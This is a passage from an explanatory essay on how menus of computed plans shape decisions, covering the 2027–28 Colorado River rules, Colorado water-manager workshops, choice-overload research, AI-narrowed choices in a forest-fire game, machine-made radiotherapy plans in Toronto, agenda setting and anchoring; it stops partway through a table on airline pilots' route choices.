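On 21 August, the Interior Department (2026), which oversees the agency, adopted the framework and the rules for 2027 and 2028. The rules cut the Lower Basin's use by 1.25 million acre-feet a year. Readers of the final statement can compare two ways of sharing such a cut, one based on the legal order of priority among water users and the other on a proposal that the three Lower Basin states submitted in May. The figures for both include an assumed reduction for Mexico.

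| | Cut by legal priority (thousand acre-feet) | Cut under the states' proposal (thousand acre-feet) |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 1,161 | 760 |
| California | 0 | 440 |
| Nevada | 89 | 50 |
| Mexico (assumed) | 250 | 250 |

The government used the states' figures for 2027 and 2028, so the biggest change to who gives up water came from bargaining among three allied states, two months after the website closed. The states may have used what they learned from the tool, but they didn't pick the split from a public menu.

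The tool gave people outside the agency access to the agency's own model and let them compare ideas under the same 8,000 futures, which is useful to a tribe or conservation group without modellers. It also probably made the alternatives more varied. But it didn't bring the states to an agreement. The Upper Basin states argued that they already use less because less snow falls, and the Lower Basin states wanted them to accept cuts as well. Simulating what each proposal would do to the reservoirs couldn't settle who has the legal right to the water.

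The two sides also faced different consequences if they failed to agree. The federal plan spared the Upper Basin states any mandatory cuts, so they had less reason to compromise than Arizona did. The Upper Basin states still disliked the plan. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, called it the worst-case scenario and said he would prefer a long-term deal, according to KSL's *Feds establish goal for Lake Powell elevations with finalized 2-year plan*.

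Nevada sued three days after the decision. One of its claims is that the government failed to consider a reasonable range of alternatives, according to the National Law Review's *Interior's Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge*. The public had been able to explore hundreds of strategies for more than two years, but that didn't protect the government from this claim, because the legal test applies to the alternatives in the impact statement. Arizona asked to join the suit in October, and the court expected the government's reply by 10 December, according to Cowboy State Daily's *AG* (2026).

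### How water managers chose among computed trade-offs

Researchers in Colorado had watched water managers use a similar kind of information more than seven years before the website opened. *Testing the potential of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms (MOEAs) with Colorado water managers* (Smith, Kasprzyk and Dilling, 2019) reports on a one-day workshop in June 2016 with four managers and five technical staff from six water utilities.

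A multi-objective evolutionary algorithm starts with a set of plans and runs each one through a simulation that scores it on several objectives. It then combines parts of the plans that did well, for example the reservoir from one and the water-saving programme from another, makes some random changes and tests the new plans. After thousands of rounds, the remaining plans approximate the Pareto front. The method suits water utilities because most already have a simulation of their system. Its drawback for a menu is that it discards plans behind the front, such as plan D in the town.

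The researchers invented a utility, Eldorado, based on an earlier workshop with managers from the same region. It had 13 ways to meet growing demand, such as building reservoirs, buying water rights and encouraging people to save water. The search produced about 1,000 plans for each climate scenario, and the researchers picked 20 by hand that covered a wide range of performance. After about ten minutes of practice with a plot about grocery shopping, participants studied these plans on laptops in parallel-coordinates plots.

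In each exercise, every participant had 10 to 15 minutes to choose two plans for further analysis. The researchers made the task harder as the day went on.

| Objectives shown | Climate | Different plans among the group's 18 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | historical | 7 |
| 4 | historical | 5 |
| 5 | 1°C warmer | 10 |
| 5 | 4°C warmer | 12 |
| 5 | 4°C warmer, plus a varied set of futures | 12 |

Smith and colleagues conclude that choices diverged as people got more information, but the table only partly supports this. The cleanest comparison is between the first two exercises, which used the same 20 plans. The group's choices became slightly more alike from the first to the second, even though the number of objectives doubled. The large increase in divergence came in the third exercise, when the researchers added an objective, a warmer climate and a new set of plans at the same time, so any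 of these could have caused it.

Individuals did change their minds when they saw more objectives. Between the first two exercises, two people kept both of their plans, three changed one and four changed both. Seven of the nine hedged by choosing, for example, one balanced plan and one that did very well on a single objective. A council that has to choose one plan can't hedge this way.

Most people looked at performance first and at what the plan would build only afterwards, if at all. In the two-objective exercise, four of the nine considered what the plans would build. One participant noted that utilities normally consider what to build first. Looking at what the plans would build helped a manager who wanted little new storage notice that some plans with low total storage spread it over several small projects, which could be harder to carry out than one large one. The model had no objective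 that measured this difficulty.

Eldorado's policy allowed water restrictions in at most five of 25 years. In the 4°C scenario, no plan on the menu had fewer than five, and those with exactly five did badly on at least two other objectives. Three participants kept to the policy anyway. Four accepted one or two extra years of restrictions, and two accepted nine because they expected lawns to have disappeared in such a climate. A program that treated the policy as a constraint would have excluded the options that six of the nine participants preferred.

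### What the managers would use the results for

Participants suggested that staff could use the menu to learn how their system's parts affect each other, and that surprising results could expose errors in a utility's model. One manager wanted to show residents how many more restrictions they would face if the utility avoided unpopular reservoirs, and another wanted to persuade a board to change its reliability policy. Participants rated the information 3.7 out of 5 for learning about their system and 3.9 for long-term planning. The managers wanted the menu mainly for understanding the problem and arguing about it with other people, and none of these uses involves picking the final plan from the plot.

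These opinions are about an imaginary utility and come from people who had agreed to spend a day on it. The researchers chose a fictional case so that participants could speak freely, but this also removed the pressures that determine real plans. Participants said, for example, that utilities avoid projects that need federal permits, which commonly take more than ten years, and may continue a project because they have already spent money on it.

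Two of the utilities had used such algorithms in their own planning, and their staff reported practical problems. Many colleagues saw the plots only once a month and needed a review at every meeting. Some surprising results turned out to be model errors. Discussions could also become difficult when a well-performing plan left out a project that someone had spent years developing.

### When a menu reaches the decision

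San Francisco's menu led to a decision because the people using it worked for an organisation that could adopt their choice. On the Colorado River, the people exploring strategies could only hope to influence the states or the federal government, and the government's final choice was not one of the five alternatives in its own draft. A public website can have less influence than a spreadsheet that a few officials use, though the officials may choose a plan that suits them better than it suits parents.

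A deadline helps, but it isn't enough to produce agreement. The old rules for the river were about to expire too, but the participants didn't agree, and the decision passed to the one party that could make it alone. A deadline is better at pushing participants to compromise when all of them would be worse off without a deal.

Planners who want a menu to shape a negotiation should probably offer it before the parties announce what they want. Officials in San Francisco could explore schedules before committing to one, but the river states published their opposing proposals only three months after the tool opened and hardly changed their positions afterwards.

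The people who have to carry out a plan also need a say in choosing it, as California found when it offered to save 440,000 acre-feet as its share of the Lower Basin proposal. Bill Hasencamp of the Metropolitan Water District, which supplies about 19 million people around Los Angeles and San Diego, said in KJZZ's *This Colorado River plan would ease Arizona water cutbacks* (2026) that the state's river board "got ahead of its contractors". His district had hoped to cover half of the savings and now might have to cover most of them. By early December, the states had sent the government a draft without the Imperial Irrigation District, the river's largest user, according to KJZZ's *Arizona moves toward finalizing Colorado River agreement, but uncertainty in California remains* (2026). Metropolitan's board had not yet approved a plan for cuts that large, and Arizona's legislature still had to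 vote.

The evidence for all of these conditions comes from very few cases. The San Francisco study appeared in a special issue of *Management Science* on people and algorithms, and the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* classifies only one of the issue's 51 papers as an implementation. Designers also have more reason to write up a success than a plan a city shelved. Boston's failure is well known partly because the same researchers later had a success to compare it with.

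## Testing whether people choose better from a menu

San Francisco's officials found a schedule they liked among several thousand, but nobody knows what they would have chosen from a list of three, or whether a single recommendation would have served the district as well. To find out whether a menu helps, researchers need at least two groups facing the same decision, one with the menu and one without. They also need a way to measure how good a decision is, which is harder because a menu can improve one measure and worsen another.

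### What a test can measure

| Outcome | One way to measure it | A weakness of the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the chosen plan | run the plan through a model and score it | the model leaves things out |
| Match with the chooser's aims | ask for aims beforehand and compare them with the choice | aims can change as people learn |
| Time | record how long the decision takes | a quick choice may be a careless one |
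| Satisfaction | ask people, on the day and again a year later | people can be happy with a poor plan |
| Learning | ask factual questions about the trade-offs | people may look up answers without understanding them |

These outcomes don't always agree. Xexakis and Trutnevyte's Swiss participants made more mistakes with sliders, but asking them only how well they understood the information would not have revealed this.

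A test should measure the quality of the menu separately from how well people choose from it. Suppose the town shows A, E and F to the resident who minds both wind and imports. Her favourite, D, is missing, and the best plan on the menu for her is A, which scores 121 by her own measure, 2 points worse than D (lower is better). If she then misreads the table and picks E, at 124.5, she loses another 3.5 points. Better explanations could prevent the second loss, but only a different menu could prevent the first.

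How well a plan matches her aims matters most to the resident, but it is also the hardest outcome to measure, since no one else knows what she wants. Researchers can get around this by giving participants their aims. For example, they could tell everyone to use this resident's weights and pay people more the better their plan scores. Plan D would then be the right answer. Drossman and colleagues did something similar when they gave chatbots hidden preferences about school schedules.

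But a test with assigned aims leaves out the main reason for showing people plans, which is that they may discover what they want only when they see it. A menu that helps people follow a formula may not help them notice that the formula is missing something. To test whether it does, researchers would have to let people bring their own aims and record how those aims change.

### Similar plans or different ones

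MGA is based on the assumption that people decide better when given a few different plans than when given similar ones. Brill and colleagues reported experimental evidence for this in 1990.

A result like this can come from the menu, from how the person uses it, or from both. In the town, the similar plans are A, B and C, and the resident's best choice is B, at 120.75. If the different plans are A, D and F, her best choice is D, at 119, so she would do better with that menu even if she were no better at choosing. But variety doesn't guarantee this gain. If they are A, E and F, her best choice scores 121, slightly worse than B.

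Variety also makes mistakes more serious. The worst choice among A, B and C leaves her 2.35 points below the best one, while the worst choice among A, E and F leaves her 3.5 points below. A varied menu therefore increases both what a careful chooser can gain and what a careless one can lose. Researchers could separate these effects by scoring the best plan on each menu before anyone chooses, then measuring how close people get to it.

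The claim also compares one kind of menu with another, so it doesn't show that either is better than a single recommended plan. Scoring performance requires known correct answers, and the complex, incompletely defined problems for which Brill and colleagues proposed MGA have none. The finding is plausible, since a list of near-copies seems pointless, but it's thin evidence for a practice now used for energy systems, rivers and school timetables. None of the later projects at Bochum, in Portugal or in Longyearbyen tested it by giving some people varied plans and others similar ones.

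### Whether more options make people choose worse

Menus also differ in length, and here psychologists have run far more experiments, though mostly on chocolates, jam and pens.

In the best-known study, published in 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store, sometimes with 6 exotic jams and sometimes with 24. More shoppers stopped at the larger display, but only 3% of them bought a jam, compared with 30% of those who stopped at the smaller one. In a second experiment, people who chose a chocolate from 30 kinds rated their satisfaction with it at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for people who chose from 6. Psychologists call such effects choice overload.

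Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 63 comparisons from 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. The smaller sets had 7 options on average and the larger ones 34. For each comparison, they calculated the difference between the two groups in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary, with positive numbers meaning overload. The difference was 0.77 in the jam study, but the average across all 63 comparisons was practically zero, at 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12).

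Some of the studies that found no effect directly repeated the original experiments. Benjamin Scheibehenne ran the jam study again in an upscale German supermarket with 504 people, about twice as many as in the original, and found no overload. Published articles were also more likely than unpublished manuscripts to report overload, so anyone who read only the journals would have overestimated the effect.

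But about two thirds of the variation in results seemed to reflect real differences between the experiments rather than chance. Much of this came from a few extreme results in both directions. Without the six highest and six lowest results, the average stayed near zero and the share attributed to real differences fell to 22%.

### Why two reviews of the same question disagree

In *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, however, Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015) found a significant overall effect after accounting for four factors they identified as making overload more likely. They analysed 99 observations from 7,202 people.

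The two reviews differ partly because they measured different things. A plain average is the mean effect across the experiments researchers happened to run. If half of them used conditions that cause overload and half used conditions that prevent it, the average could be zero even though every experiment found a real effect. An average adjusted for the conditions depends on which conditions the analyst uses as the baseline. In Scheibehenne and colleagues' regression, for example, the baseline is a hypothetical experiment in the United States, reported in a 2004 working paper, in which people made a real choice from 30 options. Neither average is the effect a council should expect, because a council has its own conditions.

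Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, add another explanation. They argue that satisfaction rises with the number of options up to a peak and then falls, and that the peak comes at different numbers of options in different situations. Nearly all the experiments compared only two set sizes, so whether they found overload depended on where those sizes lay relative to the peak.

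Here is an invented example of how this can produce an average of zero. Suppose people's satisfaction falls by the square of the difference between the number of options they see and their ideal number. The ideal is 10 options for people who find the choice difficult and 20 for people who find it easy.

| Options shown | Score when the ideal is 10 | Score when the ideal is 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
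| 6 | −16 | −196 | −106 |
| 15 | −25 | −25 | −25 |
| 24 | −196 | −16 | −106 |

An experiment that compares 6 options with 24 would find strong overload in the first group and strong benefits from variety in the second. The two results cancel out exactly when averaged, so a reader might conclude that the number of options doesn't matter, although 15 options would have worked much better than either.

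Zhang and Xu say that the pattern of conflicting results in the literature could arise only if satisfaction rises and falls like this and the peak moves. This evidence is indirect, because they inferred the curve from experiments that weren't designed to find one. A moving peak would explain why Scheibehenne and colleagues found no sign of a curve when they compared the size of the effect with the size of the larger set, since no single curve fits studies whose peaks differ. Experiments with five or six set sizes under the same conditions would test this more directly.

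### When a menu of plans is likely to overload people

Chernev and colleagues' four factors matter more to a planner than the average effect does, because a planner can influence most of them. The table's examples and remedies apply their findings to the town, where no one has tested them.

| Factor that makes overload more likely | In the town | What the planner could do |
|---|---|---|
| A more complex set of options | no plan is best on everything, and each has many attributes | group similar plans and show a few attributes first |
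| A more difficult task | the council has one evening | send the plans out two weeks earlier |
| Uncertainty about what one wants | a resident has never thought about electrolysers | discuss aims before showing any plans |
| A strong wish to decide with little effort | a tired councillor wants to go home | separate the meeting for looking from the meeting for choosing |

Single experiments in Scheibehenne and colleagues' review support several of these remedies. People choosing pencils were less satisfied with a larger set when they saw six attributes of each pencil, but not when they saw one. In a coffee study, more options reduced satisfaction only if the options were not sorted into categories. Another experiment found overload only when people chose under time pressure. Most of these experiments were small, so the direction of their results is more useful than the exact size of the effects.

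Having to justify a choice also matters. Scheibehenne and his co-workers found choice overload when people choosing a charity knew they would have to justify their decision, probably because it's harder to say why one option is better when the best ones are close together. Councillors always have to justify their choices. A record of which plans the council rejected, and why, could make this easier and would also be useful if someone sued.

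People with clear preferences are the main exception. In one of Alexander Chernev's experiments with chocolates, those who already had an ideal in mind did better with 16 options than with 4, while the others did worse with 16. This supports asking people about their objectives first, as the Bochum researchers did. It also suggests that a menu that suits a water manager could overwhelm a resident.

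We can learn little from these experiments about whether to offer three plans or six, because even their smaller sets averaged 7 options. Avoiding overload is therefore a weak reason to cut the town's list from six plans to three, but a good reason not to give residents 260 unsorted designs.

The experiments also didn't measure the quality of a decision. Scheibehenne and colleagues' data cover satisfaction with the chosen option, whether people chose at all, how strongly they preferred it and how much they consumed. They point out that "satisfaction" may mix people's feelings about the option, the process of choosing and the whole experience. Chernev and colleagues found that satisfaction or confidence, regret, putting off the choice and the likelihood of switching all work equally well for detecting overload. But these outcomes affect a town very differently. If its council puts off the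 decision, the town keeps burning imported fuel, whereas a council that mildly regrets its choice has still built something.

Putting off a decision can also be reasonable. Someone who sees 24 good jams may expect to find a good one next week, and a council may want to wait for cheaper batteries. The experiments typically lasted a single session, so they couldn't distinguish a sensible delay from a refusal to think about the choice.

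### Letting an AI system remove the bad options

In some tasks, such as classification, researchers can score the decision itself. In classification, a person has to pick the right label from a fixed list, such as a diagnosis for a scan. An AI system usually suggests one label, and the person has to judge when to trust it. Alternatively, the system can narrow the list to a few labels, called a prediction set, and the person chooses from those.

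Conformal prediction is one way to decide what goes in the set. Suppose a hospital knows the correct diagnoses for 99 old scans. For each scan, the researchers note the probability that the AI system gave to the correct diagnosis. They then find the tenth lowest of these 99 probabilities, say 0.15. For a new patient, the system offers every diagnosis it gives a probability of at least 0.15. As long as new patients resemble the old ones, the correct diagnosis will be in the set at least 90% of the time on average.

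A person who must choose from a set can't be right when the set leaves out the right answer. If the set includes the right answer 90% of the time, and a doctor picks it 95% of the time when it is there, her accuracy is at most about 86%. Such a set would help a doctor who gets 80% right on her own but hold back one who gets 90%. Larger sets leave out the right answer less often but also remove fewer wrong ones, so the best size depends on who is choosing, and researchers have to find it by trial.

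Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, report that experts using earlier systems of this kind were more accurate than either the experts or the classifier alone. They then applied the idea to sequences of decisions in which each choice affects what people can do next.

Their test was a computer game about a forest fire. The forest is a grid of 100 tiles, and some are burning at the start. At each step, the player puts out one burning tile, and then the fire spreads at random from the remaining burning tiles to some of the healthy tiles next to them. A tile that nobody puts out burns for three steps. The score is the number of healthy tiles left when the fire is over.

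The researchers trained an AI agent to estimate how good it would be to put out each burning tile. The system rescales these estimates so that the best tile gets 1 and the worst gets 0, and lets the player choose only among tiles within a margin, ε (epsilon), of the best. If the estimates are 1, 0.95, 0.91, 0.6 and 0, a margin of 0.1 leaves three tiles. With a margin of 1, the player can choose any burning tile, and with a margin of 0, she has to do what the agent would do. The system also adds a small random amount to every estimate except the best, so that the choices change gradually as the margin grows.

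This is much like the cost slack, with the agent's estimate in place of cost. But rescaling from worst to best makes the menu depend on the worst option, which a percentage slack avoids. If the town rescaled its six costs this way, A would get 1, B and C would get 0.89, and F would get 0, so a margin of 0.12 would leave A, B and C. Adding a terrible plan that costs 200 would raise F's score to 0.91, and all six original plans would pass. The reverse can happen in the game. When all the tiles are nearly equal, the system may remove some that are almost as good as the best one.

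### How the system finds the right margin

The researchers used a bandit algorithm to choose the margin. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing several machines has to find the one that pays best without spending too much on the others. Here each possible margin is a machine, and one play is a person playing the whole game with that margin.

There are infinitely many margins between 0 and 1, so the algorithm relies on the fact that similar margins give similar average scores. It works in rounds:

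1. It divides the range into two halves and tries the middle of each, 0.25 and 0.75.
2. It compares the average scores and drops any interval that is too far behind the leader.
3. It cuts each remaining interval in half and repeats the process with more games per interval and a stricter limit.

In the researchers' settings, each interval gets 4 games in the first round, 16 in the second and 64 in the third. The algorithm drops very little at first, when a few unlucky games could mislead it, and becomes stricter as its averages become more reliable.

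The researchers had 1,600 people each play ten games with various margins. Afterwards, they ran the bandit algorithm on scores drawn from the recorded games. It found the best margin with fewer games than a method that spread its trials evenly over the whole range.

With the best margin, players did 29.65% better than people who played without help, and 2.31% better than the agent playing alone. The best results came from margins of roughly 0.08 to 0.12, so the players who did best had only a little control over what happened.

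These percentages refer to a reward that is roughly minus the number of tiles lost to the fire, so they can be read as reductions in tiles lost. For every 100 tiles that unaided players lost, the agent alone would have lost about 72, and supported players about 70. Nearly all of the improvement came from removing options that the agent rated as bad. The players' own judgement added a little more, which is remarkable given how much better the agent was than most of them.

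The 2.31% figure may be slightly too high. The researchers seem to have used the same games to pick the best margin and to measure its advantage, and the best margin probably had some luck. Several margins beat the agent, so luck alone is a less likely explanation, but testing the chosen margin with a new group of players would give a more reliable estimate.

Straitouri and colleagues say that people using their system will, by design, do at least as well on average as either the person or the agent alone, because the search can always fall back on a margin of 0, which is the agent alone, or a margin of 1, which is the person alone. This requires enough games to find the best margin, and agreement on what counts as a good result.

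### What changes when nobody agrees on the score

In the game, everyone wants to save as many tiles as possible, and a computer can count the tiles saved. The researchers call the game a toy and acknowledge that the result may not carry over to other tasks.

A town planner couldn't copy the method just by replacing tiles with plans. If she tuned the cost slack to get the lowest cost in the model, the best slack would be zero, because every plan except A costs more than A. The town shows people other plans because cost doesn't measure everything that matters, and a system trained on cost alone would learn to stop showing them.

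She could instead tune the slack to one resident's preferences, which would require at least 6%, the smallest slack that lets in D. But that resident's neighbour has other preferences, so the menu would suit whoever supplied the score. Averaging residents' scores wouldn't avoid the problem either, since somebody would have to decide how much each resident counts.

Another obstacle is the number of trials needed. The bandit algorithm learned from thousands of games that lasted minutes. One run in the article had a budget of 30,000 trials, more than the 16,000 games people had played, because it could draw the same scores repeatedly. A town builds an energy system once in a generation, and it may take 20 years to find out whether the plan was good. Conformal prediction also needs past cases with known correct answers, and we don't have 99 similar towns whose best plans are known.

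These methods could still help with parts of a plan. Engineers can check whether a grid stays stable, and they have many past cases to learn from. A system could remove designs that would fail the check and let the council choose among the rest, so the score would cover only what people agree on.

### Radiotherapy plans for real patients

Radiotherapy is a harder test, because its planners have conflicting aims and their plans are used to treat patients. A plan has to give a tumour enough radiation to destroy it while sparing the healthy tissue around it. Two good planners can produce different plans for the same patient, and a physician has to judge which is better.

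Chris McIntosh and co-workers at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto wrote radiation plans for men with prostate cancer using a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the answers of many simple decision rules learned from examples. According to the study's abstract, on the French cancer institute's page *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment*, physicians compared machine-made and human-made plans without knowing which was which, so in effect they had a menu of two.

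The researchers first ran a simulation, in which physicians judged plans for past patients. They then put the system into use, so that the plan a physician selected was the one the patient would receive. Hospital Healthcare, a news site for hospital staff, reported these results:

| | Physicians selected the machine's plan |
|---|---|
| Simulation | 83% |
| Use with patients about to be treated | 61% |
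| Both phases together | 72% |

The fall of 22 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, because a gap this large would appear only about 2% of the time if the true rates were the same. The physicians still chose the machine's plan more often than the human one, but by a much smaller margin than in the simulation.

Lower trust may not be why the physicians chose the machine's plans less often when a real patient was involved. Ridley's *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?* presents the result as a question of trust, but physicians who don't know which plan came from the machine can't mark it down for being the machine's, unless they have learned to recognise its style. They may have looked more closely at both plans, or known something about a patient they had met that wasn't in the file. The two phases also involved different patients, and the machine's plans may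 have suited the first group better.

The researchers couldn't fully explain the drop. One way to investigate would be to show the plans from the second phase to other physicians as an exercise. If those physicians also chose the machine's plan about 61% of the time, the drop was probably due to the patients or the plans. If they chose it 83% of the time, the drop more likely happened because the original physicians knew that somebody was about to receive the treatment.

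This result casts doubt on most of the evidence on menus, which comes from people whose choices had no consequences, such as the residents of Longyearbyen and the Colorado water managers. Scheibehenne and colleagues did find that hypothetical and real choices gave similar results on choice overload, but the real choices in their data were mostly small purchases or gifts. People may choose a pen the same way whether or not they get to keep it, but choose a cancer treatment differently when a real patient will receive it.

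### Whether the physicians' choices were better

*The Present and Future of Artificial Intelligence in Urological Cancer*, a review, reports that physicians in the Toronto study considered 89% of the machine's plans clinically acceptable, and that using them cut the median planning time from 118 hours to 47.

About one machine plan in nine wasn't acceptable, and the physicians could spot these and use the human plan instead. This is the clearest sign in any of these studies that a second plan from another source can protect someone. But a human planner had to make that second plan. A hospital that keeps preparing a human plan for every patient as a check gives up much of the time it hoped to save, but if it stops, the physician no longer has a plan to compare with the machine's.

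Physicians also rejected many machine plans that they considered acceptable. They chose the human plan in 28% of cases, but only 11% of the machine plans were unacceptable, so in at least 17% of cases they preferred the human plan to an acceptable machine plan. Nobody can tell from the selection rates whether these patients were better off. The physicians may have noticed real advantages, or they may have habitually favoured a certain shape of dose. To find out, researchers would have to follow patients for years and compare tumour control and side effects, and they would need a great many patients because prostate cancer often progresses slowly.

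Selection rates measure what people prefer, which in this study depended on the setting. They indicate quality less reliably than the tile count in the fire game, but the tile count was available only because the game was so simple.

Later clinical work has studied the plans more than the choice between them. *A fully automated machine-learning-based workflow for radiation treatment planning in prostate cancer* reports that software can produce clinically feasible plans with one click, and that these plans fall within the range of variation between human investigators. A physician choosing between a machine's plan and a human's may therefore see no more difference than between two colleagues' plans. Both plans are usable, but a menu of the two may offer little real choice.

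McIntosh and his colleague Tom Purdie also worked on Tsang, Tsui and colleagues' *A Prospective Study of Machine Learning-Assisted Radiotherapy Planning* (2024), which moved from prostate cancer to patients receiving 54 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation) to the brain. Prospective studies, in which researchers enrol patients before treatment and follow what happens, are the right kind for this question given the gap that the Toronto team found. In the hospital network's announcement, UHN's *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it*, Purdie cautioned against assuming that laboratory results will carry over to the clinic.

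A council could run a small version of the Toronto comparison. Before a vote, it could ask half of its members to choose a plan as an exercise, then check whether they choose the same plan when the vote counts. If many switch, its workshops are a poor guide to its decisions, and it can ask those members what they noticed the second time.

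## Finding out whether the menu steered the choice

Physicians at the Toronto cancer centre were free to choose between two treatment plans, but they hadn't written either. Whoever sets the menu can determine much of the outcome without forbidding anything, because people can't choose a plan they aren't shown.

A councillor in the town might dislike high costs and wind turbines but not care about imports. He would score each plan by subtracting 1 for every point its cost exceeds 100 and 0.25 for every percentage point of wind.

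| Plan | Wind (%) | Taken off for cost | Taken off for wind | His value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 15 | −15 |
| B | 55 | 1 | 13.75 | −14.75 |
| C | 62 | 1 | 15.5 | −16.5 |
| D | 20 | 6 | 5 | −11 |
| E | 10 | 8 | 2.5 | −10.5 |
| F | 35 | 9 | 8.75 | −17.75 |

He picks E when he sees all six plans. If the planner shows him only A, C and F, he picks A, and the town gets 60% wind instead of 10%. Every plan he sees is within 10% of the least cost, the figures are correct, and A is the best of the three for him. The minutes would record that he compared three plans and preferred the one with 60% wind, which would look like support for turbines.

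He would pick D or E if either were on the menu, so the planner has to leave out both to get this result. Four of the 20 possible three-plan menus do that. A planner who chose three plans at random would therefore leave him with 55% wind or more one time in five, so the result alone doesn't prove that anyone meant to steer him.

### One offer, take it or leave it

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published the best-known model of this power, the agenda-setter model, in 1978. In the model, an official who wants to spend as much as possible proposes a budget, and voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level the official can't change. Suppose the deciding voter would like to spend $10 million, dislikes overspending and underspending equally, and faces a fallback of $4 million. He prefers any budget between $4 million and $16 million to the fallback, so the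 official proposes just under $16 million and wins. With a fallback of $2 million, she could get almost $18 million.

Suppose the town's planner wants as much wind power as possible and can offer the councillor one plan. If the councillor refuses it, the town keeps its present energy system. The planner's best offer depends on how much the councillor dislikes that system.

| His value for the present system | Plans he would accept instead | The planner's offer | Wind (%) |
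|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | D, E | D | 20 |
| −16 | A, B, D, E | A | 60 |
| −17 | A, B, C, D, E | C | 62 |

The model makes strong assumptions. One official controls what goes to the vote and makes one final offer. She knows what the deciding voter wants and how he values the fallback, and he understands both options and votes for the one he prefers. If she thinks he values the present system at −16 when he values it at −14, she offers A and loses the vote. Voters who expect another vote next year may also reject an acceptable offer in the hope of a better one.

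Offering a menu instead of a single plan reduces the planner's influence only if the menu includes something the chooser likes better than that plan. It can even increase her influence if the chooser can't reject every option. A councillor who values the present system at −12 would vote down A if it were the only plan offered, but he would pick it from a menu of A, C and F if he couldn't refuse all three.

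### Where the sliders start

The model assumes that choosers know what they want. When they don't, how a menu presents its options can also affect what they pick, even if no option is missing.

Demski, Spence and Pidgeon (2017), in *Effects of exemplar scenarios on public preferences for energy futures*, tested this with my2050, a web tool the British government launched in 2011. Users set each of 14 levers, such as nuclear power and home insulation, to one of four levels, 0 to 3. They can't submit a design until it cuts the country's emissions in 2050 to 20% of their 1990 level.

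In August 2012, 1,800 people in Great Britain used the tool and started with every lever at 0. Another 204 started from a "high-technology" design that relied on nuclear power and on capturing the carbon from coal and gas plants, and 210 started from a "low-carbon living" design that relied on renewables and on people using less energy. Both designs already met the target, and the instructions were to explore and change them. The table gives the share who finished with each lever at its highest level, with the lever's starting level in brackets.

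| Lever | All levers started at 0 | High-technology start | Low-carbon living start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon capture | 20.3% (0) | 44.1% (3) | 12.4% (0) |
| Nuclear power | 13.3% (0) | 27.5% (3) | 7.1% (0) |
| Offshore wind | 37.1% (0) | 30.9% (0) | 69.5% (3) |
| Home efficiency | 50.0% (0) | 32.4% (1) | 75.7% (3) |

A minister who wanted evidence that the public backs carbon capture could quote 44%, and an opponent could quote 12%.

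Demski and colleagues explain the differences as anchoring, but the home-efficiency row suggests another cause as well. That lever started higher in the high-technology design than in the version with every lever at 0, yet fewer people finished with it at the top. Anchoring would have had the opposite effect. The emissions target is a more likely cause. People who started from 0 had to raise several levers before they could submit anything, while people who started from a finished design could stop at any time. Starting from 0 therefore takes more work and changes the answers, so it isn't a neutral baseline.

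Some preferences appeared whatever the starting design. In the high-technology group, 74% of people set solar, marine and hydro power to one of its two highest levels, although it started at 0 and their starting design already met the target. Few people in any group wanted large cuts in manufacturing. The starting design had the most influence on choices about carbon capture, nuclear power, biofuels, heating and travel. The researchers suggest that people had weaker or more mixed feelings about these.

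Asking people whether they liked their designs wouldn't have revealed any of this, because the three groups were about equally happy with them, even though those who started from a finished design spent less time on it. A survey of general opinions afterwards wouldn't have shown the effect either, because the tool made people slightly more favourable to renewables by about the same amount in each group.

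Starting values can also affect the preferences that planners collect before there is a menu. The interviewers at Bochum used bisection to draw value curves, and with this method a first suggestion of 500 truck deliveries may lead to a different answer from a first suggestion of 800. *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* reports, from an experiment with 320 people, that the starting point in bisection could affect the result. Any ranking based on those answers would include the error, and nobody could detect it from the ranking alone.

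### Order, defaults and decoys

People also tend to favour options that come first, so some American states rotate the order of candidates' names between ballots. They tend to favour the default too, meaning the option they get by doing nothing, which is why more employees join a pension scheme when their employer enrols them automatically. Accepting a default can be reasonable. A resident who finds plan A already selected on the town's website may take it as the planners' recommendation and reasonably give that some weight. But the resident would be misled if A was selected only because it comes first in the alphabet.

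A decoy is an option that few people want but that makes another option look better. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described it in 1982. In the menu of A, C and F, plan C could work as a decoy for A. C costs more than A and has more wind, so anyone who minds both will prefer A. C is harder to compare with F, which costs more but has much less wind. Someone who can't decide between A and F may settle on A because it is clearly better than C.

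The councillor would pick A over F without a decoy, so C doesn't change his choice. It could sway a colleague who takes off 0.36 for each point of wind, because she values A and F equally, at −21.6. Later researchers have often failed to reproduce the decoy effect when people saw pictures or descriptions of the options instead of numbers. Decoys are therefore mainly a concern in tables of figures, which is how planners usually present their plans.

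### A poor suggestion to airline pilots

In all of these examples, every option was at least reasonable. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied what happens when a computer suggests a poor plan. They gave 30 airline pilots, who had flown an average of 9,300 hours for airlines, a tool for changing a flight's route in the air to avoid bad weather. Ten pilots, picked at random, used each of three versions:

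- In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route on a weather map, and the computer worked out the altitude, fuel and arrival time.
- In the constraints version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route that met them.
- The automatic version had both of these features and also showed a suggested route at the start of each case.

The software treated the weather forecast as certain, which was a weakness in storms. All the pilots worked through the same four cases in the same order.

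| Case | What the table counts | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | chose the computer's route, close to a storm | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 2 | chose the more efficient northern route | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
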